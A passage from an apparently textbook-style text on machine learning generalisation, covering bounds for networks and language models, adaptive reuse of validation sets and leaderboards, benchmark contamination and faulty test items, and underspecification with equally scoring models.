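Bazinet and colleagues bound the risk of an ordinary network by comparing it with a surrogate, a second predictor that already has a good bound. The network can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so its risk is at most the surrogate's risk plus their rate of disagreement. Measuring disagreement requires fresh inputs but no labels. The best surrogate on CIFAR-10 was a network trained on a random part of the data and scored on the rest, so the 17.4% in the table also depends on a held-out test. A bound based on the size of the weights was $3.8 \times 10^{21}$ percent for the same network.

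Göring and colleagues split the training data into five parts and train five extra networks, each without one of the parts. For each extra network they measure three rates:

- how often a simple classifier is wrong on the omitted part, when it labels each image by its nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer
- how often that classifier disagrees with the extra network on the omitted part
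- how often the extra network disagrees with the fully trained one on unlabelled images

If the fully trained network misclassifies an image, at least one of these three things must have happened. For the team's best CIFAR-10 network, the rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, and the margins of error brought the total to 12.4%. Scoring the extra network directly on the omitted part would give a tighter limit, because that network's error can't exceed the sum of the first two rates. The team uses the nearest-neighbour classifier for diagnosis. When they widened a network past the interpolation threshold, the classifier's error fell steadily, and only its disagreement with the network rose and then fell. They conclude that the peak of double descent arises in the network's final layer.

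### One token at a time

The usual loss for a language model is $-\ln p$, measured in nats, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of $\ln 50{,}000$, or about 11 nats. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 14% for the right token.

Tokens in the same document depend on each other, so they are not iid. A bound can treat whole documents as the examples, but modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Lotfi and colleagues obtained informative document-level bounds in 2024 by compressing models more than a hundredfold. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues say in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (2025) that this much compression severely impairs a model.

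Finzi and colleagues instead bound a token-by-token risk, which Lotfi's group had also introduced in 2024. Take every position in the training text, keep everything before it exactly as it was, and draw the next token again from the true distribution of language. The risk is the expected loss on these redrawn tokens, averaged over all $D$ positions:

$$R(h) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p_h(X_k \mid X_{<k}) \,\big|\, X_{<k}\big]$$

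For a fixed model, the difference between the actual loss at each position and this expectation is zero on average, given all the earlier text. The sum of these differences therefore tends to stay small compared with the number of positions, just as a gambler's winnings in a fair game tend to stay small compared with the number of rounds, even if each stake depends on earlier results. Weighting models by description length extends this limit to a model that training picked using the same text.

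Let $N$ be the number of parameters, $b$ the number of bits used to store each one, and $V$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The description costs about

$$C = \frac{N}{D}\, b \ln 2$$

nats per training token. Storing parameters with so few bits, known as quantisation, turns the trained model $h$ into a slightly worse model $h_q$. The loss also needs an upper limit, because a model that gives the right token a probability of zero has an infinite loss. Finzi and colleagues therefore mix the quantised model's probabilities with an even guess over the vocabulary. The bound for the resulting model $h_{sq}$ is

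$$R(h_{sq}) \le R_S(h) + C \ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + \big(R_S(h_q) - R_S(h)\big)$$

Here $\Sigma$ measures how much the actual losses vary around the losses that the model's own probabilities imply. By taking this variation into account, Finzi and colleagues make the main term proportional to $C$, where earlier token-level bounds had $\sqrt{C}$.

The illustration uses 20 training tokens per parameter, close to the best ratio for a fixed training budget, and three bits per parameter. This makes $C$ about 1/9 and $\Sigma$ about 1/10.

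| Part of the bound | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| Description cost times random-guess loss, $C \ln V$ | 1.22 |
| Mixing in an even guess, $\sqrt{2C}$ | 0.47 |
| Loss from quantisation | 0.10 |
| Variation of the loss, $\Sigma\sqrt{C}$ | 0.03 |
| Total | about 1.8 |

With a training loss of about 2 nats, the bound is 3.8 nats, compared with 11 for random guessing. The training loss corresponds to a probability of 14% for the right token, and the bound to about 2%. The bound is far from tight, but it is informative for a model with billions of parameters.

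The team tested the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters whose training text is public. They used versions saved partway through training, at about 20 tokens per parameter, and stored each parameter in four bits. They left out the largest model because it failed to quantise properly. The bound fell as the models grew, partly because the training loss fell. Quantisation also did less damage to larger models, and $\Sigma$ shrank from about 0.75 for the smallest model towards a fitted floor of 0.27. The two largest terms stayed the same because they depend only on the ratio of parameters to tokens and on the number of bits. Models trained on more than 20 tokens per parameter have a smaller $C$. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, those two terms would total less than 0.1.

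A second argument suggests that the description length per token also falls with scale. In this argument, a sender and a receiver start with the same untrained model. The sender encodes the first piece of text using the model's probabilities, and both then train on it. They repeat this until the receiver has the whole text and the same trained model as the sender. The message therefore contains both the text and the model, and its length is the sum of the losses during training. Subtracting the final model's loss on the same text leaves an estimate of the information in the model. For Pythia, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. But it was larger than the plain count of bits at every size tested, and would fall below it only at 20 to 30 billion parameters. It also assumes that the final model gives about the shortest possible encoding of the text, which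 nobody has proved.

The bound covers only the next token after contexts that occurred in the training text. A predictor that recognised every training context and guessed evenly after any other could have a low token-by-token risk and be useless on a new document. The bound also doesn't cover text that the model writes itself, because after a few words the context includes the model's own output. For training contexts, it applies only to the quantised model with an even guess mixed in, which has a share of about 10% in the illustration. Finzi and colleagues regard the step from single tokens to full sequences as an open problem.

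### New documents, classifiers and rewarded answers

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, prove an upper bound on the loss of two unmodified models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B, on new 32-token pieces of text from the same source. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates a model's internal activity by combining a few features from a large dictionary. Because both networks are fixed in advance, the bound only has to count the possible choices of a pool of features. With 70,000 test sequences, the bound for Gemma-2B was 13.6 bits per token, compared with a measured loss of about 6.4 and a loss of 18.0 for random guessing.

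Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the fixed model would give a tighter limit. With 70,000 sequences, the Hoeffding margin would be less than 0.1 bits, while the feature count alone adds about 6.5 bits to their bound. They argue that their bound has the advantage of linking performance to a sparse internal structure. The evidence for that link is weak, because the pool for GPT-2 contained 24,399 of the 24,576 features in the dictionary.

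Bazinet and colleagues used surrogates to bound the loss of two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, that they had trained to judge whether Amazon reviews were positive. The bounds apply to the unmodified classifiers on new reviews from the same source. The loss cannot exceed 0.18. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059. GPT-2 had a slightly lower test loss, 0.010, but its bound was 0.152 because its surrogate was much worse.

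Other language models learn from rewards. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model produces answers to problems, and a program rewards the answers it can confirm, for example by running code against tests. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derive a lower limit on the accuracy of a model trained in this way. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the accuracy is at least the average score on $m$ training problems with $r$ random answers each, minus

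$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{r}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + 2\ln b + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $b$ is now the number of bits in the compressed change to the model. To deal with the random answers, the proof draws all the random numbers in advance, independently of the model. Each answer is then a fixed function of the problem, the model and those numbers. The original model adds nothing to $b$ because it was fixed before this training began.

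Keeping $b$ small takes several stages. Zhu and colleagues first train a teacher, a version of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B with many adjustable parameters. They then train a student version with very few adjustable parameters to match the teacher's token probabilities on the student's own answers. Finally, they round each of the student's adjustable parameters to one of five values. With 64 answers to each of 456,285 problems, a change of 6,000 bits would lower the limit by 7.6 percentage points.

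The tests covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and translating questions into database queries. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. Its guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below its measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy. The guarantee applies to the rounded student, not to the more accurate teacher, and only for new problems from the same distribution. It also requires the original model to be independent of the training problems. Many of these came from public collections, so the model may already have been trained on some of them.

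### Whether a bound explains anything

Testing on fresh data usually gives a tighter limit than any of these bounds, but a bound can be computed from the training examples, so nobody has to hold data back. Researchers also hope that bounds will explain generalisation by identifying a property that good networks share. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many proposed properties fail a basic check because they change greatly when the training settings change slightly, even if the network predicts about as well as before.

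One such property is the path norm, which multiplies the weights along every route from input to output and combines the results into one number. Zhang and Louis trained the image network ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, using 100 to 50,000 training images. With stochastic gradient descent, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, another common optimiser, it dropped to about 0.1 and neither rose nor fell steadily with more data. Lowering Adam's step size from 0.01 to 0.001 brought the path norm back above 100,000, from which it fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. The test error hardly differed between the three settings. In a similar experiment with noisy labels, changing Adam's step size by the same factor reversed the relation between the path norm and the amount of noise.

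The path norm also kept changing after the networks had fitted every training image, falling slowly with stochastic gradient descent but rising about a hundredfold with Adam. Such measures are unreliable partly because many modern networks rescale their internal signals, so multiplying certain weights by a constant leaves every prediction unchanged. Zhang and Louis construct pairs of training runs that return the same predictor at every step, although the weights are far larger in one run than in the other. A measure based on the size of the weights therefore gives the two runs very different values.

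A standard PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to the settings, but it gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothes and CIFAR-10, although their test errors were clearly different. Zhang and Louis also object to the 2022 compression bounds. As the training set grew, the compressed network's training error rose until it was close to its test error, while the description term hardly changed. The bound was tight largely because compression had already made the training error high, which doesn't explain why an uncompressed network with almost no training error generalises.

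Zhang and Louis accept that a useful measure should depend on the optimiser, because different optimisers can return different predictors, but they say the measure should change only when the predictions do. Stability alone is not enough, because parameter counts were stable in their tests but can't distinguish a network trained on true labels from one trained on random labels.

Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Louis proposed a bound in 2020 that did better. It uses the probability $p$ that a network with random weights fits the whole training set. If $Q$ is the prior restricted to the networks that fit, the PAC-Bayes divergence is exactly $\ln(1/p)$. Since these networks make no training errors, the risk is at most roughly $\ln(1/p)/n$. Hard or noisy data have fewer simple fits, so $p$ is smaller and the bound is higher. In the experiments, the bound ranked the three image collections correctly,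 rose with label noise, and roughly followed the fall in test error as the training set grew.

This bound doesn't depend on the optimiser, so it cannot explain differences between training methods. Zhang and Louis estimated $p$ with a Gaussian process, which approximates very wide networks but leaves out how ordinary networks learn new internal features during training. They also reduced each image collection to a yes-or-no task. The guarantee covers a function drawn at random from those that fit the data, rather than the particular network a developer releases.

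## Choosing among models by their validation score

Developers mostly choose a model by its validation score rather than its generalisation bound. They train many candidates with different settings, score them all on the same validation set and keep the one that scores highest. This usually finds a good model, but on average its validation score overestimates its performance on new data, even if every validation example is a fresh iid draw from the right distribution.

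### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a team trains 1,000 models, each of them truly right on 80% of inputs, and scores them on 2,000 examples. Suppose too that the models err independently of each other. Chance moves each score up or down, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points, and the team picks the model that chance favoured most. That model appears to be right on about 82.9% of inputs, but on new examples it will be right on 80%, like all the others. The overstatement grows with the number of candidates, though more and more slowly:

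| Candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80% |
| 10 | 81.4% | 80% |
| 100 | 82.2% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 82.9% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 83.4% | 80% |

A margin of error calculated without accounting for the other 999 models would put the winner's accuracy between about 81.2% and 84.6%, a range that excludes the true value.

The team loses nothing by picking this model, since the others are no better, but the reported score is wrong. If the models differ in true accuracy, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose their true accuracies vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the same as the variation due to chance. The winner then has a validation score of about 84.1% and a true accuracy of about 82%, so half of its lead over the average is due to chance.

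If the team fixed all $k$ candidates before seeing any scores, the bound for finite classes covers all their scores at once, with $k$ in place of $|H|$. With 2,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin around every score is 3.0 points for one model, 5.1 for 1,000 and 6.6 for a million. To get a 3.0-point margin for the chosen model, the team can score it once on 2,000 further examples that were not used to choose it.

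### When each score guides the next attempt

Developers rarely fix all the candidates in advance. A developer looks at the first score, changes a setting, looks at the second score and changes something else. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis. Each new model depends on the validation examples through the earlier scores, so the bound above no longer applies.

Hardt and Recht show how much damage choosing models by their validation score can do, using an artificial strategy that resembles the common practice of combining several models into one. Their example has 2,000 yes-or-no labels decided by coin tosses, so no predictor can have a true accuracy above 50%.

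1. Draw 1,000 predictors that answer at random, and get a score for each.
2. Keep those that were right on more than half of the examples, which will be about 500 of them.
3. Build one more predictor that gives the majority answer of the 500, and get its score.

The best of the 1,000 random predictors will score about 53.6%. The majority vote will score about 65%, although its true accuracy is 50%. Each predictor kept in step 2 agrees with the hidden labels more than half the time, by about 0.9 points on average, and the vote combines these small advantages into a large one. Its score overstates its true accuracy by about 15 points, roughly three times what the bound would allow for 1,001 models fixed in advance.

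With this strategy the error grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, compared with $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$ for fixed candidates. No strategy can do very much worse, because a score on $n$ examples can take only $n+1$ values. If a developer always reacts to the same scores in the same way, there are at most $n+1$ possible second models, $(n+1)^2$ possible third models and so on. These possible models form a tree that doesn't depend on the data, so the union bound applies to it. But the tree is so large that the bound is weak. With 2,000 examples, the bound on the error is about 13 percentage points after 10 scores and 43 after 100, and it passes 100 after about 530.

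Ordinary, seemingly careful work can cause the problem too. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 measurements per example, none of them related to the label. The analyst kept the measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, took the 500 with the strongest correlation in training, and combined them into a classifier by vote. The classifier was right on over 63% of the holdout examples but only 50% of new ones, because the analyst had used the holdout set both to pick the measurements and to score the classifier. Cross-validation, which rotates the parts of the data used for training and checking, would not have helped, since it would also have used the same data for both steps.

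### A holdout set that tolerates reuse

Dwork and colleagues propose putting an algorithm called Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst can do anything with the training data but can only put questions to the holdout set, such as "what is this model's error rate?" Thresholdout starts with a threshold, for example 0.01, and a budget $B$, and handles each question as follows:

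1. Compute the answer on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than the threshold plus some random noise, return the training answer.
3. If they differ by more, return the holdout answer with random noise added, draw new noise for the threshold and take 1 off the budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

As long as the analyst's models don't overfit the training data, the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout set except that it agrees with the training set. When a model does overfit, the noise protects the holdout set by making the algorithm differentially private, which means that changing any one holdout example would barely change the probabilities of the possible answers. Any model the analyst builds from those answers therefore cannot depend much on particular holdout examples, and so cannot fit their chance features.

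The number of questions can be exponentially large in $n$, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits stays well below $n^2$. With the constants as stated, the simpler of the theorem's two conditions requires about 69 million holdout examples to answer 1,000 questions to within 5 points at 95% confidence with a budget of 10. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these constants for direct use. In their simulation, they set the threshold to 0.04 and used less noise than the proof needs. The reported accuracy of the useless classifier stayed within about 4 points of its true accuracy. When they made 20 of the measurements weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

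A second method, SparseValidate, answers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model has failed a check, and stops after $B$ failures. With $m$ questions, there are at most about $m^B$ possible sequences of answers, so reusing the validation data can multiply the chance of being misled by at most about $m^B$.

### The Ladder

Machine learning competitions have the same problem. On Kaggle, a website that hosts them, participants submit predictions for a test set whose labels they can't see. Kaggle scores each submission on one part of the test set and shows the result on a public leaderboard. It keeps the scores on the other part private until the competition ends, then uses them to pick the winner. Participants can adapt their submissions to the public scores for as long as the competition runs.

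Blum and Hardt (2015) point out in *The Ladder* that a leaderboard only has to show each team's best result so far, so it can withhold most scores. Their algorithm takes a step size $\eta$ and starts with no posted error rate.

1. Compute the new submission's error rate on the hidden labels.
2. If it is lower than the posted rate by more than $\eta$, post the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.
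3. Otherwise, leave the old rate in place and reveal nothing else.

The random-voting strategy gets little out of this, because most of the random predictors produce no score at all. An error rate can't fall below zero, so the posted rate can drop only about $1/\eta$ times, however many submissions a team makes. This prunes the tree of possible models drastically. With a suitable $\eta$, the error of the posted rate after $k$ submissions is at most of order

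$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

For 2,000 examples and the best choice of $\eta$, Blum and Hardt's inequality gives a limit of about 28 points after 1,000 submissions and 33 after a million. These limits are still loose, but they hardly grow with the number of submissions. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can accurately score many more than $n^2$ adaptively chosen models. This result doesn't apply to the Ladder because it isn't designed to score every model.

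A good $\eta$ is hard to choose before a competition starts, so Blum and Hardt also describe a version of the Ladder that sets its own step. It posts a new rate only if the improvement is larger than the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They tried it against a version of the random-voting strategy with 4,000 hidden labels. Kaggle's method, which reported every score to five decimal places, soon gave badly inflated results, while the Ladder's bias stayed small. They then replayed 1,785 submissions from a real contest to predict the quality of photographs. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had, and the few differences in the top ten were not statistically significant.

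A team can get round the limit by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if a participant opens ten, the organiser needs ten times as much data. Blum and Hardt suggest running one copy of the algorithm for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, so that the number of accounts doesn't matter.

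### New test sets for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years. If adaptive choice did as much harm as it can in theory, much of the reported progress would have been illusory. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested a wide range of published models on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 new ImageNet images. They took the new images from the original sources and followed the original instructions for choosing and labelling them as closely as they could.

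| Benchmark | Model | Right on old test images | Right on new test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | best network tested | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | random features, not a deep network | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | best network tested | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Accuracy on the new test images was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet. Chance could explain only about one point of the drop. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the better models lost less. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. If later models had scored higher because of years of tuning on the old test images, their gains should have been smaller on the new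 ones.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were simply a little harder. For ImageNet, they had shown each candidate image to at least ten paid workers, who marked whether it showed the object in question, as workers had done for the original set. They then made three test sets from the same pool. For the set that produced the results above, they chose images so that the share of workers who had selected them matched the share for the original images, and average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. It was 3.2 points lower on a set of images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2.1 points higher on a set of the images that workers had selected most often. All three sets had correct labels, yet accuracy varied between them by about as much as it did between AlexNet's successors.

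This is good evidence against the worst kind of adaptive overfitting, in which newer models improve only on the old test set. But tuning may still have inflated every model's score by about the same amount. Recht and colleagues note that testing for this would probably require a second test set drawn from exactly the same distribution as the first, and they knew of none for either benchmark.

Most Kaggle competitions divide the test set at random into public and private parts. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In nearly all of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the two scores rose together and stayed close to equal. The gaps were somewhat larger among the top tenth of submissions, which had adapted most to the public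 part. Public scores overstated the accuracy of these top submissions by about 1 point in one competition with 24,532 submissions, and slightly understated it in another with 24,263.

Roelofs and colleagues found five accuracy competitions with larger average gaps between public and private scores, and attributed most of these gaps to flaws in the data. One competition had a split that was not iid, one took its test data from the brain recordings of only seven people, and three had a public or private part with only 90 to 209 examples. They suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. Their most sensitive test found more differences between public and private scores than chance should produce, especially among the top submissions, but it wrongly treated the submissions as independent. A little overfitting was therefore probably common, but not enough to change which submissions ranked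 near the top.

### Why reuse did so little harm

Part of the explanation is that real models tend to get the same inputs right and wrong. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of images. Models with the same accuracies but independent errors would have matched on only 62%.

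If two models make nearly the same errors, a validation sample that overstates one model's accuracy also overstates the other's, so testing both gives the developer hardly more chance of a lucky score than testing one. In the opening example, any two independent models with 80% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 68% of examples, and the best of 1,000 has an expected lead of 2.9 points. If every pair matched in this way on 87% of examples, the expected lead would be only 1.8 points.

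The same overlap improves the guarantees. For a test set of 50,000 images and models with a typical accuracy of 75.6%, an exact version of the union bound allows about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, with at most a 5% chance that any score is off by more than one percentage point. Taking the models' similarity into account raised this number about fourfold. Mania and colleagues also prove a version for adaptive choice, but it helps only if all the models the developer might have tried, not just those actually tried, are similar enough.

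Hardt and Recht add that researchers tend to publish a model only if it clearly beats the previous best. If they also ignore smaller differences in their own work, they are in effect following the Ladder. Neither explanation would protect a benchmark against someone who set out to exploit it, and Hardt and Recht doubt that the two together are the full explanation.

### Private attempts on a public leaderboard

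Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. Users see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into a score for each. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises the practice of letting some developers privately enter several variants of a model, look at the scores and publish only the best. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the highest score by about 50 points. On the site's chess-style scale, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of votes against the other model.

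Some of that gain may be real, because the best of 20 different variants is probably better than a typical one. Luck alone would produce a 50-point lead among 20 identical variants only if each score had a standard error of about 27 points, which corresponds to roughly 170 votes per variant. With 3,000 votes each, luck would add only about 12 points. It would add nothing if the published score counted only votes cast after the developer chose a variant.

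Even when the gain is real, comparisons between developers are misleading if only some of them can test models privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that only a handful of developers knew about private testing, and that some used it much more than others. A developer who enters one model competes against the best of another's 20, so the ranking partly measures the number of attempts. Outsiders can't correct for this because the correction depends on $k$, and they don't know how many variants a developer withdrew.

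### Questions seen in training, and questions with wrong answers

Selection inflates a score only when someone picks the best of several candidates, but contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, can inflate the score of a single model tested once. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's problems but has memorised the answers to a random 20% of them. It will score 68% and rank above an uncontaminated model that can solve 65%. Knowing how many candidates were compared does not help to correct this error, and neither does a larger test set with the same share of memorised problems.

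Faulty test items instead make scores too low. If the answer key is wrong, or an automatic check rejects valid solutions, a model loses points for correct work. This doesn't average out over many examples, because every model that answers such an item correctly loses the same point.

Contamination and faulty items can occur together. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems in which automated tests decide whether a model's code is right. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or 16% of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. The share among the other 362 is probably lower, since models usually pass those tests. A model that remembers the accepted solution to a faulty problem will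 pass, even though a different correct solution may fail. Among models that already solve most of the sound problems, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory instead of better programming. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer had value as a measure of coding ability. New problems would remove the advantage of having seen the old ones, but tests written in the same way would still reject correct solutions.

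## Predictors with equal scores and different behaviour

Several predictors may get almost the same score on a large, uncontaminated test set with sound labels and still behave differently. Two predictors with the same average loss may give different answers for the same person, and they may differ far more on inputs unlike those in the test. Developers usually pick one predictor and treat the rest as interchangeable with it, which is safe only if they all behave alike.

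### The near-optimal set

For a hypothesis class $H$ and a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, the near-optimal set contains every predictor whose risk is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class:

$$H_\varepsilon = \Big\{ f \in H : R(f) \le \min_{g \in H} R(g) + \varepsilon \Big\}$$

Predictors whose expected loss is close to the lowest form what many researchers call the Rashomon set. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name in 2001 from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give contradictory but equally plausible accounts of one crime. Nobody can compute the expected loss exactly, so researchers use the loss on a finite sample. For a few simple classes of predictor, they can list the whole set. *Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) cites such a count for COMPAS, a much-studied collection of records for predicting whether defendants will reoffend.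 More than 1,000 small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions, came within 1% of the best performance. With neural networks, researchers can only sample the set by training many times.

Predictive multiplicity occurs when members of the near-optimal set give different answers for the same input. Two common measures of it are ambiguity, the share of inputs on which at least two members disagree, and discrepancy, the largest share on which any one member disagrees with a chosen reference predictor. Suppose ten predictors each differ from the reference on 1% of inputs, and each on a different 1%. The discrepancy is then 1%, but the ambiguity is 10%.

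A very good score limits how often two predictors can disagree. If two yes-or-no predictors disagree on an input, one of them must be wrong, so two predictors with a risk of 5% can disagree on at most 10% of inputs. But this limit holds only for inputs from the distribution on which both have that risk.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors with equally good scores on held-out data from the training distribution. This is a problem when those predictors behave differently in use, on inputs from beyond that distribution. A well-behaved predictor may be among them, but selecting only on the score does not favour it. D'Amour and colleagues separate this problem from the case in which a misleading shortcut lowers the risk on the training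 distribution. Such a shortcut should produce the same defect in every training run, whereas an underspecified pipeline can return a good predictor in one run and a bad one in another.

### What more test data can settle

In the papaya market described earlier, soft fruit is orange and hard fruit is green. One rule uses colour and the other uses softness. If one papaya in 10,000 breaks the pattern, the rules disagree only on those exceptions, so their risks differ by at most 0.01 percentage points. A test set of 10,000 papayas will contain about one fruit that could separate them. On another island, half the papayas may be soft and green. The rules will disagree on all of those, and one rule will misclassify at least half of them.

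A test set of ten million papayas would contain about 1,000 exceptions, enough to show which rule does better on the kind of exceptions that reach this market. If no exceptions reach the market, the two rules will score the same on every test set, however large.

With enough iid test data, we can rank predictors by their risk on the training distribution as precisely as we like, but we cannot establish which will behave well on other distributions. If two predictors disagree on a share $p$ of inputs from the training distribution, their risks there differ by at most $p$. On another distribution, they may disagree on every input, and the one that scored slightly worse on the training distribution may perform better.

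### Two epidemics with the same beginning

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard model of epidemics that has only two unknown numbers. In a population of $N$ people, $S$ are still susceptible, $I$ are infected, and the rest have recovered. The transmission rate is $\beta$, and an infected person stays infectious for $D$ days on average:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S - \frac{I}{D}$$

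At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and the second equation reduces to

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \Big(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\Big) I$$

The number of infected people then grows exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts determine this difference but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. The rate is 0.2 a day with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$, and also with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. In both cases the number of infected people doubles about every three and a half days.

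The number of infected people peaks when each one infects, on average, exactly one other before recovering, which happens when $S/N = 1/(\beta D)$. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives the share of the population infected at that moment:

$$\frac{I_{\max}}{N} = 1 - \frac{1 + \ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}$$

| | $\beta = 0.3$, $D = 10$ | $\beta = 0.7$, $D = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
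| People infected by each early case, $\beta D$ | 3 | 1.4 |
| Share infected at the peak | 30% | 4.5% |
| Share infected at some point | 94% | 51% |

A health service that can cope with one of these peaks may be overwhelmed by the other. Holding back some of the early days as a test set would not distinguish the two fits, because both predict those days equally well. Even when 1,000 people in a million are infected at once, the two growth rates are about 0.1996 and 0.1976 a day, a difference that ordinary reporting errors would hide.

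In the simulation, D'Amour and colleagues generated the case counts from the model itself, so the learner had the right equations and only needed to estimate $\beta$ and $D$. They fitted both by gradient descent from various initial guesses for $D$, and the guess determined which pair of values they got. Two fits that matched the observed counts equally well differed by orders of magnitude in their predicted peaks. Epidemiologists avoid this by using other evidence, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus, which help to estimate $D$, and surveys of how often people meet, which help to estimate $\beta$.

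### Training again with another random seed

In a neural network, the initial guess for $D$ usually corresponds to the random seed. This is the number from which a computer generates all the "random" choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks several times with different seeds and checked that the iid scores were nearly equal. They then ran stress tests, which evaluate the networks on inputs chosen to probe one particular kind of behaviour.

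For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet. They also further trained BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million other images, on ImageNet in 30 separate runs. The stress tests used ImageNet test images with strong artificial distortions, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

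| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undistorted | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The evidence for underspecification is the spread between runs, since the lower accuracy of every network on distorted images might just mean that these images are harder. The accuracy of the ResNet-50 runs varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If every run had the same true accuracy, chance would produce a spread of at most about 0.2 points on 50,000 images, so most of the 2.4-point spread must come from real differences between the networks. A run's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on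 distorted ones, nor did its accuracy on one distortion reliably predict its accuracy on another.

Two ResNet-50 runs gave different answers for 16% of ImageNet images on average and for 51% of ObjectNet images, even though their overall accuracies on ObjectNet were close.

The same thing happens with far simpler predictors. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. People often inherit variants in clusters, and scores commonly use one variant to represent each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for the pressure inside the eye, each with different representatives, using data from people the study classed as British. All 1,000 did about equally well on other British people but varied much more on people outside that group. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0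 no relation. The representatives chosen by a standard tool did slightly better than random choices on British people but no better on the others.

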